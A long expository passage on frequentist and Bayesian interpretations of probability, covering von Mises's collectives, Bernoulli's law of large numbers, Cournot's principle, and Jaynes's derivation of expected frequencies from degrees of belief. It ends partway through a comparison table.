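Von Mises also uses the axiom of randomness to derive the rule for multiplying probabilities. If 1 has a limiting frequency p in a collective, then "keep every result that follows a 1" is a place selection, so 1 must also have frequency p among the results it keeps. Since a proportion p of all results are 1, and a proportion p of those are followed by another 1, two 1s in a row occur with frequency p × p. The rule fails for the alternating series, where p is 1/2 but two 1s in a row never occur.

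Von Mises applied this to sets won by the first player to win two games. Suppose one player wins 60% of single games. If every set ran to three games, that player would win all three with frequency 0.216 and exactly two with frequency 3 × 0.144 = 0.432, and so would take 0.648 of the sets. In practice nobody plays the third game once the set is decided, so the next set starts one game earlier and the games are grouped differently. Von Mises could prove from his axioms that the limiting frequency of won sets is the same in both arrangements. He overstated his case when he added that no rival approach could solve the problem, since anyone who treats the games as independent gets 0.36 + 2 × 0.144 = 0.648 for the second arrangement without imagining an infinite series.

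The axiom of randomness can cover only some selection rules. If it covered every conceivable subseries, one of them would contain only the 1s, and no series with mixed results could be a collective. Abraham Wald and Arthur Copeland proved that collectives exist for any set of selection rules that one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church proposed allowing only the rules that a mechanical procedure could carry out.

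However, Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a series can satisfy the two axioms with a limit of 1/2 and still have at least as many 1s as 0s up to every point. In Kolmogorov's theory, a fair coin has probability 0 of producing such a series. Spanos cites Ville's result as one reason von Mises's definition fails on purely mathematical grounds.

Collectives do not remove the dependence on order either. A series and its rearrangement may be two different collectives with different probabilities. Von Mises accepted this because he held that a probability has no meaning until one specifies the collective.

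### "Utter nonsense" about Mr. X

He also told the statisticians that an event has a probability only as a member of a well-defined sequence. To find a probability of death, one takes a large group of healthy men aged forty and marks a 1 for each who lives to be forty-one and a 0 for each who does not. Each man's year is one trial. The frequency describes the whole sequence of men, not any one of them.

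In an earlier book, which Yap (2022) quotes, von Mises called it "utter nonsense" to give a particular Mr. X, aged forty, a probability of 0.011 of dying within the year, because Mr. X belongs to many populations. Adding similar women to the group, or removing the unmarried men, would give a different figure for him. (Choosing a reference class is a difficulty for other readings of probability too.) Von Mises insisted that knowing a person's health in detail would make no difference, because the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person.

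He also refused to discuss the probability that Napoleon was a historical person and not a solar myth. He admitted that people use the word "probable" for such questions, but pointed out that they also use "energy" in ways unrelated to physics, and that no physicist feels obliged to account for those uses.

William Feller took a similar view in a textbook used by generations of mathematicians. He said that his system had no place for the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, which Laplace had calculated. Feller wrote that before speaking of this probability we would have to agree on an idealised model, something like "out of infinitely many worlds one is selected at random". He thought that such a model would be easy to construct but "both uninteresting and meaningless".

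Feller's objection differs slightly from von Mises's. Von Mises rejects probabilities for single events, including the next toss of a coin, unless one treats the event as part of a collective. Feller asks for an agreed model of how the event comes about, which we have for the next toss of a coin but not for the next sunrise.

Hájek thinks von Mises's view commits him to more than he said. If only infinite series have probabilities, "probability of death" has no meaning even for a million or a billion people. Every population an insurer deals with is finite, so strictly speaking no statement about probability would apply to it. Yet an insurer with 100,000 customers like Mr. X would be foolish not to set aside money for about 1,100 deaths.

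### Idealisation and stable averages

Critics of von Mises complained that all real series are finite. He replied that every straight line anyone has drawn is finite too, but geometers still work with infinite lines because notions such as parallels make no sense for short segments. Likewise, the collective is a theoretical model of the long but finite series that people observe.

This deals fairly well with the complaint that nobody could toss a coin forever, since a geometer doesn't need anyone to be able to draw an infinite line. But it doesn't help with finite records. The idealisation in geometry is harmless partly because a segment determines the whole infinite line that extends it, whereas a thousand tosses, as in the example above, do not determine the limit of the series that continues them.

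Frequentists can also define probability without an infinite series of trials. Venn and von Mises were first impressed by how little the relative frequency varies in games of chance, and in many large populations, once the number of trials is large. A cautious frequentist can simply say that the probability of heads is the value near which the frequency settles in long runs. Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of modern statistical testing, similarly spoke of stable long-run frequencies.

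Treating probability as a stable average answers more of Hájek's objections than one might expect. A coin tossed a million and one times can be fair, because its frequency of heads only has to be near 1/2. Nine heads in ten tosses can be misleading, because ten tosses are not a long run. Rearranging the tosses in a finite run does not change the overall frequency. And a long record is at least relevant to the probability, because it is a sample of what the word "probability" refers to.

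This view loses precision because "near" and "long" have no exact meaning here. It cannot distinguish a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.50001 unless someone tosses the coin billions of times. It also doesn't solve the problem of the coin that is melted after one toss. One could say that such a coin *would* have had a stable average, but that brings back the hypothetical series, if only a finite one.

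Philosophers of probability have mostly concluded that frequentists cannot defend their account of what probabilities are by calling limiting frequencies an idealisation. An ideal gas is an idealisation of real gases, and a physicist can say how real gases differ from it. A frequentist could do the same only if there were a real probability that the limiting frequency approximates, and anyone who believes in such a probability no longer thinks that probability is frequency.

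### Spanos on models

Spanos, an econometrician, agrees with many of these criticisms but thinks they apply to the wrong theory. He rejects finite frequentism, and he regards von Mises's collective as a mistake that philosophers have wrongly taken for the frequentist position. He argues that statisticians start from a statistical model, a set of assumptions about the mechanism that generates the data.

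For a coin, the model consists of the assumptions that each toss has two possible results, that heads has the same probability θ on every toss, and that the tosses are independent. Given these assumptions, the relative frequency of heads converges to θ with probability 1, a theorem that Émile Borel proved in 1909. Spanos identifies the probability of heads with this limit. (To the charge that this is circular, because the theorem itself mentions probability, he replies that the theorem is pure mathematics.)

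Borel's theorem describes the mechanism that produces the results, not any particular series of them. The model allows an endless series of heads, but all the series that fail to converge to θ have a combined probability of 0. This answers Hájek's point that a fair coin could land heads forever, which refutes frequentism only if we define probability by the series that actually occurs. The theorem also answers the objection that reordering the results can change the limit. If the tosses are independent and all have the same θ, any order chosen without looking at the results satisfies the same assumptions, so the relative frequency has the same limit with probability 1.

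A frequentist still has to connect the model to the actual coin. Spanos (2017), in *Frequentist Probability*, does so by treating the data as a "truly typical" outcome of the mechanism the model describes, an assumption he holds can be tested. One test counts runs, which are unbroken strings of the same result. A fair coin tossed independently 200 times should produce about 100 runs. A perfectly alternating series has 200, so the test would reject the model even though exactly half the tosses landed heads.

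Spanos notes that the theory of algorithmic complexity, which Kolmogorov helped to create, defines "typical" without mentioning probability, so the word need not presuppose it. A typical series is incompressible, meaning that the shortest computer program that prints it is about as long as the series itself. A million tosses that alternate perfectly between heads and tails are far from incompressible, because a one-line program can print them. Incompressible series pass every computable test for results of a fair coin.

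#### Repeatable in principle

For Spanos, repetition requires only that one could run the model's mechanism again, which a computer can do in a moment. He thinks critics are wrong to imagine a physical apparatus that must last forever. In Good's example, a man who may have extrasensory perception makes nine correct guesses out of ten, a result with a frequentist figure of 11/1024. Checking this figure doesn't require testing thousands of people who lack the power. One can program a computer to make ten random guesses, repeat this 10,000 times, and find that about 107 of the repetitions contain nine or ten correct guesses.

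The repeated trials need not be alike or independent, although von Mises's axioms more or less required both. A statistician can model a series in which each value depends on the one before, or in which the average follows a steady trend, as long as some features of the mechanism stay constant. Venn's drifting series can be modeled this way if the drift follows a stable pattern. One year of prices is then a single run of a mechanism that could have produced different prices.

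Spanos thinks the problem of the single case also "vanishes" if we replace "collective" with "statistical model" in von Mises's claim that probability makes sense only relative to a collective. In the coin model, the next toss has probability θ of landing heads, whichever toss it is, and we can say so without mentioning an infinite series.

This reply works for the next toss of a familiar coin. It also helps with a coin that somebody melts after one toss, provided that evidence about similar coins supports a model. But it assigns the same θ to every toss, so it describes a particular toss only as one of its kind. Two people who know different things about how someone will throw the coin will need different models, and the mechanism's θ does not determine how confident either of them should be.

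Truly unique events are harder. One can write a model in which a particular candidate wins the 2020 presidential election with probability 0.7 and simulate it a million times. The simulation shows what the model implies but not whether 0.7 is right, and the result of the one real election is compatible with any probability between 0 and 1. Feller's infinitely many worlds would be just as easy to simulate. Any meaning that Spanos's approach gives to probabilities comes from testing the model's assumptions against data, which requires repeated observations in fact as well as in principle, though they can be observations of many similar things.

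Hájek's strongest argument against limits was that any finite record is logically compatible with any limit. Spanos can still learn from such a record, though the hypothetical frequentist officially cannot. A thousand heads in a row, for example, are good grounds for rejecting a model with θ = 1/2. This requires treating a result that is extremely improbable under a model as evidence against that model, a further rule that Borel's theorem does not contain.

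### Do working frequentists hold the view at all?

Some people who work with statisticians say they have never met one who believes probabilities are frequencies. In their experience, a colleague who calls a method "frequentist" means only that it is not strictly Bayesian, or that one should judge it by how well it would perform across the range of data it might be applied to. Such a person may use the coin model without any opinion about what θ really is.

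If this is right, Hájek's objections don't apply to most practising frequentists, because the objections all attack the claim that probability is identical to frequency, which these frequentists never made. It also changes the dispute with Bayesians. A statistician who recommends a test because it will wrongly reject a true hypothesis only 5% of the time is making a claim about long runs of tests, and can defend it without defining probability.

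But the statistician still has to say what the 5% refers to. The frequency in a long run of actual tests will rarely be exactly 5%, and nobody will observe the frequency in an endless run. Many statisticians leave this choice to philosophers, but then they have no ground for telling a Bayesian that a hypothesis *cannot* have a probability, because that prohibition follows from the frequency definition they say they never held.

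## What does Bernoulli's theorem say, and what does "probability" mean in it?

Getting seven heads in ten tosses of a fair coin is not surprising, but getting seven thousand heads in ten thousand tosses would be astonishing. The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli proved a theorem that explains the difference. It appeared in 1713, eight years after his death, in his book *Ars Conjectandi* (The Art of Conjecturing).

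Bernoulli's theorem, also called the weak law of large numbers, applies to independent trials, where learning some outcomes does not change the probability of the others. The outcome being counted must also have the same probability p on every trial. Over many such trials, its relative frequency is probably close to p. More exactly, for any margin around p and any probability below 1, the relative frequency has at least that probability of falling within the margin if the number of trials is large enough.

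### The proof

The usual modern proof is shorter than Bernoulli's and uses an inequality of the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev. Each trial scores 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. The mean of a score is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities, so here it is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The variance is the mean of the squared distance from the mean. A score of 1 is 1 − p away and a score of 0 is p away, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

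The relative frequency in n trials is the sum of the scores divided by n.

1. Means add, so the sum has mean np and the relative frequency has mean p.
2. Variances of independent scores add too, so the sum has variance np(1 − p). Dividing by n divides squared distances by n², so the relative frequency has variance p(1 − p)/n.
3. Let m be the probability that the relative frequency misses p by at least e. Those cases alone contribute at least m × e² to the variance, so m × e² cannot be more than p(1 − p)/n.

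Dividing by e² gives the result:

probability of missing p by at least e ≤ p(1 − p) / (ne²).

The right-hand side shrinks towards 0 as n grows, whatever e is, and this proves the theorem.

For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and a margin of 0.01, the bound is 0.25 / (10,000 × 0.0001) = 0.25. The probability of getting between 4,900 and 5,100 heads is therefore at least 0.75. The actual probability is about 0.956. Chebyshev's inequality gives a much lower figure because it uses only the variance.

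As a fair coin is tossed more times, the share of heads typically gets closer to one half, even though the number of heads typically gets further from half the tosses. The typical gap (the standard deviation) is 5 heads in 100 tosses and 50 heads in 10,000, so it falls from 5% of the tosses to 0.5%. The probability of exactly half heads also falls, from about 0.08 for 100 tosses to 0.008 for 10,000, so the theorem would be false without a margin around one half.

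### What Bernoulli wanted

Bernoulli intended the last part of his book, which Oscar Sheynin translated as *On the Law of Large Numbers* (2005), to apply probability to "civil, moral and economic affairs", but he never finished it. In his day, people calculated a probability by counting equally easy cases. This works for dice because the inventors of dice games designed them so that the cases would be equally easy. But nobody can count the diseases that might attack a human body at each age, or the changes that the air undergoes in a month.

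Bernoulli proposed to find the ratio of cases from experience. If 200 of 300 men of the same age and constitution as a certain Titius died within ten years, one may conclude that Titius has twice as many cases for dying in the next ten years as for surviving them. He thought even a very stupid person knows that more observations make such a conclusion safer. He believed nobody had asked whether certainty keeps growing with the number of observations or stops at some level, such as two-thirds, however many observations are made.

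Bernoulli's example is an urn containing 3,000 white pebbles and 2,000 black ones. Someone who does not know these numbers draws a pebble, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. Bernoulli asked how many draws would make it over a thousand times more likely that the share of white pebbles drawn lies between 29/50 and 31/50 than that it lies outside that range. He expanded a power of a sum of two terms, in which each term of the expansion gives the number of ways to get a particular count of white pebbles, and showed that the terms near the largest one together outweigh all the others. He calculated that 25,550 draws are enough. For odds of ten thousand to one, 31,258 draws are enough, and each further tenfold increase in the odds takes another 5,708. More draws can therefore bring the probability as close to 1 as desired.

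Bernoulli's estimate is larger than necessary, since about 6,500 draws would be enough for the thousand-to-one odds. The statistician Karl Pearson called it crude, but Chebyshev's inequality would require about 600,000 draws.

### Two probabilities

In the fair-coin example, 1/2 is the probability of heads on a single toss, and 0.956 is the probability of a statement about the relative frequency of heads in 10,000 tosses. This report calls the second kind of probability Q. Bernoulli used different terms for the two, a ratio of cases for the pebbles and "more likely" for the result of the draws. Modern statements of the theorem use "probability" for both.

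In *The Theory of Probability* (2004), a reprint of an essay he wrote for general readers in the 1950s, Kolmogorov points out that we cannot avoid Q. A die could show a six on every one of n throws, with probability (1/6)ⁿ, so nobody can be certain that the frequency will be near 1/6. Any useful statement about how close the frequency will be must therefore have its own probability.

We calculate Q from p. Because the tosses are independent, we multiply to get the probability of each possible sequence of heads and tails, then add the probabilities of the sequences that have about the right number of heads. According to the chapter *The first limit theorem* (2013), nobody disputes what Bernoulli proved, but the interpretation he intended is still controversial. An important question is what Q means to someone who is about to toss the coin.

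### Q as a frequency

On the frequency reading, Q must be a relative frequency in a series of trials, each of which is a whole set of 10,000 tosses. A Q of 0.956 then means that in 1,000 such sets (ten million tosses), about 956 of the sets would contain between 4,900 and 5,100 heads.

The word "about" is a problem. If we treat the sets as trials and apply the theorem again, we find a probability of at least 0.89 that the share of successful sets lies within 0.02 of 0.956. But the 0.89 must also be a frequency, this time in a series of runs of 1,000 sets each. It too will hold only approximately, and so on without end. Kolmogorov describes this regress and accepts that the last stage always involves probabilities in a "primitive imprecise sense". He thought every mathematical model had the same difficulty. A model differs somewhat from what actually happens, and a model of those differences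 has errors of its own, so at some point we have to use a model without analysing its errors. This is a reasonable attitude for a scientist, but it leaves "probability" undefined at the stage where the analysis stops.

A frequentist can stop the regress by starting from an endless series. As Vovk explains, von Mises cut a single infinite series into consecutive sets of n trials. Q is then exactly, not just approximately, the limiting proportion of sets in which the frequency is near p. This requires von Mises's axiom of randomness as well as a limit. A series that alternates forever between 10,000 heads and 10,000 tails has a limiting frequency of heads of 1/2, but each of these sets of 10,000 is all heads or all tails. The theorem therefore adds to von Mises's definition of probability that, in a random series, the frequency is already near its limit within most sets of moderate length.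 But it implies nothing about the sets that anyone will actually toss, since any finite beginning is compatible with any limit.

Other frequentists, such as Venn and Robert Leslie Ellis, defined probability directly as frequency, which left the theorem with no role (Shafer and Vovk 2006, *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*). Reznikov, in *Bernoulli's theorem and Kolmogorov's request for the proximity of probability and frequences*, argues that on a consistent frequency reading, probability and frequency are close because frequencies are stable, not because of the theorem. This seems right, because if "probability" means the value near which frequencies settle, only experience can show that they settle.

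### Q as a degree of belief

On the belief reading, p and Q are both one person's degrees of belief at one time. This reading avoids a regress because Q doesn't need a series of sets to give it meaning.

If someone believes to degree 1/2 in heads on each of four tosses and considers the tosses independent, their degree of belief in each of the 16 possible sequences should be 1/16. Fourteen of the sequences contain one, two or three heads, so a ticket that pays 1.00 if any of these 14 occurs is worth 14/16, or 0.875, to this person. Selling it for 0.80 would be inconsistent, because 14 separate tickets, one on each of those sequences, would together pay the same and cost 0.875. Bernoulli's theorem extends this calculation to large numbers of tosses. With 10,000 tosses, the same person should believe to degree 0.956 that there will be between 4,900 and 5,100 heads.

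So, given what people expect of single trials, the theorem determines how strongly they should expect a frequency. It assumes that they regard the trials as independent. This is a strong assumption, because someone who makes it and starts with a degree of belief of 1/2 in heads must keep that degree of belief even after seeing 9,000 tails in a row. Most people would by then suspect that the coin was biased, and a person who is unsure of p needs a different argument. As with the person who was 0.9 confident of heads, nothing follows about what the coin will do.

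Bernoulli's own view was partly of this kind. He defined probability as a degree of certainty, which differs from complete certainty as a part differs from the whole. He thought that the fall of a die is fully determined by its position and speed when it leaves the hand, and that we call it chance only because we know too little. But the proportion of white pebbles in an urn does not depend on what anyone knows. In his theorem, p describes the urn, and Q describes how certain someone should be about the draws. Using both together requires the same extra assumption as Good's example of the tall Englishmen, that anyone who knew the proportion would have that degree of belief in drawing a white pebble.

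### Q as practical certainty

One can also treat a Q close to 1 as a reason simply to expect the event. Bernoulli called something "morally certain" if its probability was too close to complete certainty for the difference to be noticed, and gave 999/1000 as an example. He wanted the authorities to fix a limit so that judges would know when they had enough evidence.

The French mathematician and economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot went further in 1843. A heavy cone could in theory balance on its tip, but the probability is so small that we call it physically impossible. Cournot argued that we can learn about the world from probability theory only because we treat such events as impossible. Cournot's principle is the rule that we do not expect an event to happen if it was named in advance and given a very small probability. The French mathematician Émile Borel called it "The Single Law of Chance",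 according to *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016).

Kolmogorov adopted the principle in 1933 to link his axioms to experiment. Shafer and Vovk translate the two rules he gave:

- **Principle A.** One can be practically certain that, if a trial is repeated many times, the relative frequency of an event will differ only slightly from its probability.
- **Principle B.** If the probability of an event is very small, one can be practically certain that it will not happen on a single trial.

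Principle B is Cournot's. Borel and Paul Lévy thought that Principle A follows from it by Bernoulli's theorem. For example, the probability that the frequency of heads in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin will miss 1/2 by 0.02 or more is less than 0.0001. If we treat all 10,000 tosses as one trial, then by Principle B we can be practically certain that such a miss will not happen, which is what Principle A asserts for the coin. The regress ends here because "practically certain" is not another number that needs interpreting.

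The derivation assumes that Principle B applies to the large trial and that we may multiply the probabilities of the single tosses. Shafer and Vovk doubt that this is always safe, since a model that is accurate enough for one trial may not be accurate enough for thousands. If a coin's probability of heads is really 0.51, treating it as fair makes hardly any difference on one toss. Over 10,000 tosses, it makes the expected number of heads wrong by 100, which is twice the standard deviation. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024) makes the multiplication an explicit part of the principle, and treats the principle as a test of whether a set of probabilities fits an experiment. Vovk thinks Kolmogorov probably kept Principle A, even if it could be derived, because it gives a way to measure probabilities and a reason for the axioms.

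The condition that the event be named in advance is essential, because every particular sequence of 10,000 tosses has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, yet one of them is going to happen. Kolmogorov also warned that even if each of many events is practically certain, it may not be practically certain that all of them will happen. In any one set of 10,000 tosses, we can be practically certain that the frequency will be within 0.02 of 1/2, but in 100,000 such sets we should expect it to fall outside that range about six times.

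#### Strong and weak versions

Some authors prefer a weaker version of the principle, on which events of small probability happen *rarely* in repeated trials. Combined with Bernoulli's theorem, this implies only that the frequency is *usually* near p. Someone who has made a single set of 10,000 tosses still has to assume that it is one of the usual sets. Kolmogorov thought this reasonable only if we have grounds for believing that the set has "no special features".

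The German philosopher Johannes von Kries rejected the strong version in 1886. He accepted Bernoulli's theorem, but thought it showed only that a large gap between the observed frequency and the probability is as improbable as some other improbable event, such as a long run of successes. He did not think it showed whether such a gap would occur. Emanuel Czuber, who wrote an influential German textbook, similarly objected that an event can happen however small its probability.

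Shafer and Vovk suggest that this is partly a quibble about words, since von Kries would also have acted as if the improbable event would not happen. But Cournot had a reason for insisting, because if probability theory never rules anything out, no observation can count against a claim about probabilities.

It is harder to say how small a probability must be before we can neglect it. Borel thought we could neglect a probability of 10⁻⁶ on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the scale of the Earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos. Kolmogorov wrote that artillery officers neglect probabilities of 0.05 because a stricter standard would take more shells or time than they have, but he thought 0.05 was clearly too lax for serious science. The threshold therefore depends on what is at stake. Cournot's principle is advice about what to expect, and rejecting it does not contradict any of the axioms.

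### Does the theorem prove that probability is frequency?

Bernoulli's theorem connects a probability p to the relative frequency in a long run of trials, but using the theorem to define p as that frequency would be circular. The theorem assumes that each trial has a probability p and that the trials are independent, and independence is itself defined by probabilities.

The conclusion also contains the word "probably". If we read that word as a claim about frequencies, we get either the regress or an endless series. If we leave it out, the conclusion is false, because a fair coin can land heads every time. Bernoulli left it out at the end of his book, where he wrote that if observations went on for all eternity, probability would turn into complete certainty, and we would find that everything in the world follows fixed ratios.

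Bernoulli's theorem is true even when there is no trial to repeat. Of the 1,024 possible strings of ten 0s and 1s, 672 contain four, five or six 1s. Of all strings of 10,000 digits, about 95.6% contain between 4,900 and 5,100. For p = 1/2, the theorem is a fact about counts like these, and it would still be true if every coin in the world always landed heads. We need a further assumption to infer from it which strings coins will produce.

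Part of the confusion comes from the name "law of large numbers." *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) notes that it came to mean both Bernoulli's theorem and the conclusion people draw from it using Cournot's principle, that the frequency *will* be close to the probability. The theorem is mathematics, but the conclusion is a prediction about the world.

Lévy was more careful than most to keep probability distinct from frequency. He held that Bernoulli's theorem and Cournot's principle together make probability a physical constant, like length or weight, which we measure by observing frequencies. On this view, an observed frequency is evidence about a probability, just as a ruler's reading is evidence about a table's length.

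In *Bernoulli's golden theorem in retrospect* (2021), Spanos calls the theorem the first formal justification of the frequentist interpretation. His own model-based frequentism relies on theorems of this kind, but he does not identify probabilities with relative frequencies. He treats stable frequencies as evidence of a probability only when the model's assumptions fit the data.

### From the frequency back to the probability

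Bernoulli's theorem starts from a known p and draws a conclusion about the frequency. Bernoulli wanted to go the other way, from the deaths of 300 men to Titius's chances of survival. This step looks trivial, because if the frequency is within 0.02 of p, then p is within 0.02 of the frequency.

The statistician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms call this "Bernoulli's swindle" in *Ten Great Ideas about Chance* (2018), which Spanos quotes. They sum up the reasoning as "if frequency equals chance, then chance equals frequency", and say that it fails when one tries to make it precise. The economist John Maynard Keynes had complained in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that Bernoulli "proves the direct theorem only". In his foreword to the translation, Sheynin considers this complaint unfair. Abraham de Moivre, a leading expert on probability in the following generation, also claimed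 without hesitation to have solved both problems. According to Sheynin, Thomas Bayes was the first to see that they were different.

An example shows how the step can fail. A bag contains a million coins, one with heads on both sides and the rest fair. Someone draws a coin and tosses it ten times. With a fair coin, the frequency of heads will be within 0.45 of 1/2 unless all ten tosses come out the same, which has a probability of 2/1024. With the two-headed coin, the frequency always equals p, which is 1. So whichever coin it is, the probability that the frequency will be within 0.45 of p is at least 0.998.

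Suppose that all ten tosses land heads. Reversing the statement, we would say there is a probability of at least 0.998 that p is within 0.45 of 1, and so that the coin has two heads. But if we tossed every fair coin in the bag ten times, we should expect about 977 of them to land heads every time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that this coin has two heads is only about 0.001.

The swindle is to keep the probability at 0.998 after seeing the result. Before the tosses, 0.998 was the right probability that the frequency would be close to p. The ten heads are strong evidence that this was one of the rare cases where the frequency is not close to p.

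#### Spanos's defence

Spanos thinks the charge is misplaced. A frequentist treats p as an unknown constant, so p has no probability given the data that Bernoulli could have confused with something else.

Spanos also thinks the theorem supports a legitimate inference about p. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, the probability that the observed frequency misses p by at least e is at most 1/(4ne²), whatever p is. Someone who doesn't know p can therefore calculate an interval, extending e on either side of the observed frequency, by a method with a known minimum probability of covering p. Jerzy Neyman developed such "confidence intervals" in the 1930s, and Spanos regards Bernoulli's theorem as a basis for them. He admits that once the data are in, the interval either contains p or does not, and that nobody can then say it contains p with probability 0.998. He also agrees that it is wrong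 to conclude that p roughly equals the observed frequency, but he attributes the mistake to ignoring the uncertainty of a single estimate.

The bag of coins suggests that both sides have a point. If someone tossed every coin in the bag ten times and calculated the interval each time, about 998 intervals in every 1,000 would contain the coin's p, as Spanos promises. But of the roughly 978 coins that landed heads all ten times, only one would have an interval that contained its p. Someone who held one of those coins and knew how the bag was filled would be foolish to rely on the overall rate.

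Kolmogorov's condition that a series should have "no special features" applies well here. Inferring the probability from the frequency is reasonable when nothing about the result, or about how the trials came about, suggests that the series is one of the exceptions, but ten heads from that bag do suggest it. Bernoulli could fairly reply that people who study diseases rarely know anything like the contents of the bag, and that with 25,550 draws most prior opinions about the urn would hardly matter. But he would then be relying on assumptions about prior opinions, which are not part of his theorem.

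Keynes was also cautious because he agreed with an objection that the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made to Bernoulli in a 1703 letter, that taking account of all the circumstances matters more than subtle calculation. Bernoulli largely agreed. He wrote that when we ask whether young men in general will outlive old ones, we can go only by their ages, but when we ask about the young Petrus and the old Paulus, we should also consider their health and how well they look after themselves. If Titius is already ill, the 300 men are the wrong group to compare him with, and observing another 25,000 like them would not help.

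## How does a prediction about frequencies follow from degrees of belief?

Yudkowsky remarked in an online discussion that one can derive frequentist probabilities from subjective ones, but not the other way around. A reader asked for a technical derivation or a text containing one. One person answered that a well-calibrated person who independently believes N different things to degree p can expect about pN of them to be true. But people are calibrated when a fraction x of the events they give probability x occur, so this answer assumes the agreement with frequencies that the reader wanted explained. Another person pointed to E. T. Jaynes's book, which is a better place to look.

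Jaynes (1995), in *Probability Theory*, treats probability as an extension of logic to cases where information is incomplete. On this view, the relative frequency in a series of trials is an unknown quantity that a person can have degrees of belief about before the trials take place. They can use their beliefs about single trials to calculate the frequency to expect and how far the actual frequency is likely to be from it.

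### The expected frequency

Suppose someone is about to watch n trials. Let A₁ be the statement that the outcome occurs on trial 1, A₂ that it occurs on trial 2, and so on. Each trial again scores 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so the relative frequency f is the sum of the scores divided by n.

"Expectation" is another name for the mean, so the expected score on trial 1 is P(A₁). For two trials, the expected total is

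2 × P(A₁ and A₂) + 1 × P(A₁ only) + 1 × P(A₂ only).

One of the two units in the first term can go with "A₁ only" and the other with "A₂ only". Since P(A₁ and A₂) + P(A₁ only) = P(A₁), and the same holds for A₂, the expected total is P(A₁) + P(A₂). Adding the remaining trials one at a time and dividing by n gives the first formula:

expected f = [P(A₁) + P(A₂) + ... + P(Aₙ)] / n.

The expected frequency is the average of the single-trial probabilities. This holds even if the trials are dependent or of different kinds. Someone who believes to degree 0.3 that it will rain, to degree 0.6 that the train will be late and to degree 0.9 that their team will win should expect 1.8 of these three things to happen, a frequency of 0.6.

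The ten chips, six red and four blue, show that dependence makes no difference. Someone draws chips from a bag without putting them back. The first is red with probability 6/10. If it was red, five of the remaining nine are red, and if it was blue, six are. The probability of red on the second draw is therefore

(6/10 × 5/9) + (4/10 × 6/9) = 54/90 = 6/10.

Jaynes shows that the person's probability of red is 0.6 on every draw, as long as the person does not know the result of any other draw. The expected share of red is therefore 0.6 for any number of chips drawn, although each draw changes what is left in the bag.

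The formula also works when the person doesn't know what is in the bag. Suppose the share of red chips is either 0.2 or 0.8, and both seem equally likely. The expected share is then (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5, which is also the probability of drawing red. Jaynes considers this rule, that a probability equals the expectation of a fraction, one of the most useful for making physical predictions. But he calls "expectation" a poor name, because it is often a value that one knows to be impossible, as 0.5 is here.

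### The spread

To find how far f is likely to be from its expectation, we can calculate its variance. Each score misses its own expectation by some amount, and f misses its expectation by the average of these amounts. Squaring that average produces two kinds of term:

1. Each miss multiplied by itself. As in the proof of Bernoulli's theorem, its expected value is P(Aᵢ) × (1 − P(Aᵢ)).
2. The miss on one trial multiplied by the miss on another. The product of two scores is 1 only if the outcome occurs on both trials, so the expected value of this term is P(AᵢAⱼ) − P(Aᵢ)P(Aⱼ), where AᵢAⱼ means "Aᵢ and Aⱼ".

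There are n terms of the first kind and n(n − 1) of the second, since each pair appears in both orders. This gives the second formula:

variance of f = (1/n²) × [ sum over trials of P(Aᵢ)(1 − P(Aᵢ)) + sum over pairs of (P(AᵢAⱼ) − P(Aᵢ)P(Aⱼ)) ].

The pairwise term is easier to understand after using the definition of conditional probability, which turns it into

P(Aᵢ) × [P(Aⱼ | Aᵢ) − P(Aⱼ)].

The bracket is how much the person's degree of belief that the outcome occurs on trial j would change if they learned that it occurred on trial i. The term is positive if they would become more confident, negative if they would become less confident, and zero if their confidence would not change.

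When every trial has the same probability p and every pair has the same pairwise term c, the formula shrinks to

variance of f = p(1 − p)/n + (1 − 1/n) × c.

As n grows, the first part approaches zero and the second approaches c. More trials therefore bring the frequency reliably close to its expectation only if c is zero or close to zero.

Suppose an insurer covers a thousand houses on one flood plain, and each has a probability of 0.01 of flooding this year. The expected number of flooded houses is ten. But if the river floods either all of them or none, the actual number will be 0 or 1,000, and learning that one house has flooded would raise the probability for every other house from 0.01 to 1. Insuring more houses on the same plain would not make the fraction that flood easier to predict.

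Negative terms have the opposite effect. For the chips, the probability that two draws are both red is 6/10 × 5/9 = 1/3, so c is 1/3 − 0.36, or about −0.0267. If someone draws all ten chips, the first part of the variance is 0.24/10 = 0.024 and the second is 0.9 × (−0.0267) = −0.024. The variance is therefore zero, as it should be, because six of the ten chips are certain to be red.

Chebyshev's inequality completes the derivation by showing that a frequency with a small variance is unlikely to fall far from its expected value, whatever makes the variance small. So if a person's beliefs about single trials and pairs of trials make the variance tiny, coherence requires them to be nearly certain that the frequency will be close to its expected value. Bernoulli's theorem is the special case in which all the trials have the same probability and the covariances between them are zero.

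### Three coins with a probability of 1/2

Anna is sure that a coin is fair and that its tosses are independent. Ben knows nothing about his coin and considers every possible bias, from "never heads" to "always heads", equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. Laplace's coin, whose probability of heads is either 11/20 or 9/20, is an intermediate case.

Before seeing any tosses, all three should give heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss. By the first formula, they should also expect a frequency of 1/2.

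We can find the probability of each possible number of heads for Ben's coin by imagining a machine that picks a random number between 0 and 1 and makes it the coin's bias. For each toss, the machine picks another random number in the same way and records heads if that number is below the bias, so a coin with a bias of 0.7 lands heads with probability 0.7. After n tosses, the machine has picked n + 1 numbers by the same method, so the bias is equally likely to have any rank among them, from smallest to largest. The number of heads is the number of picks below the bias, so every number of heads from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1).

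For two tosses, this gives no heads, one head and two heads a probability of 1/3 each. Ben's pairwise term is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. For 10,000 tosses there are 10,001 possible numbers of heads, and 201 of them are from 4,900 to 5,100.

| | Anna: fair coin | Laplace: 11/20 or 9/20 | Ben: bias unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads on any one toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
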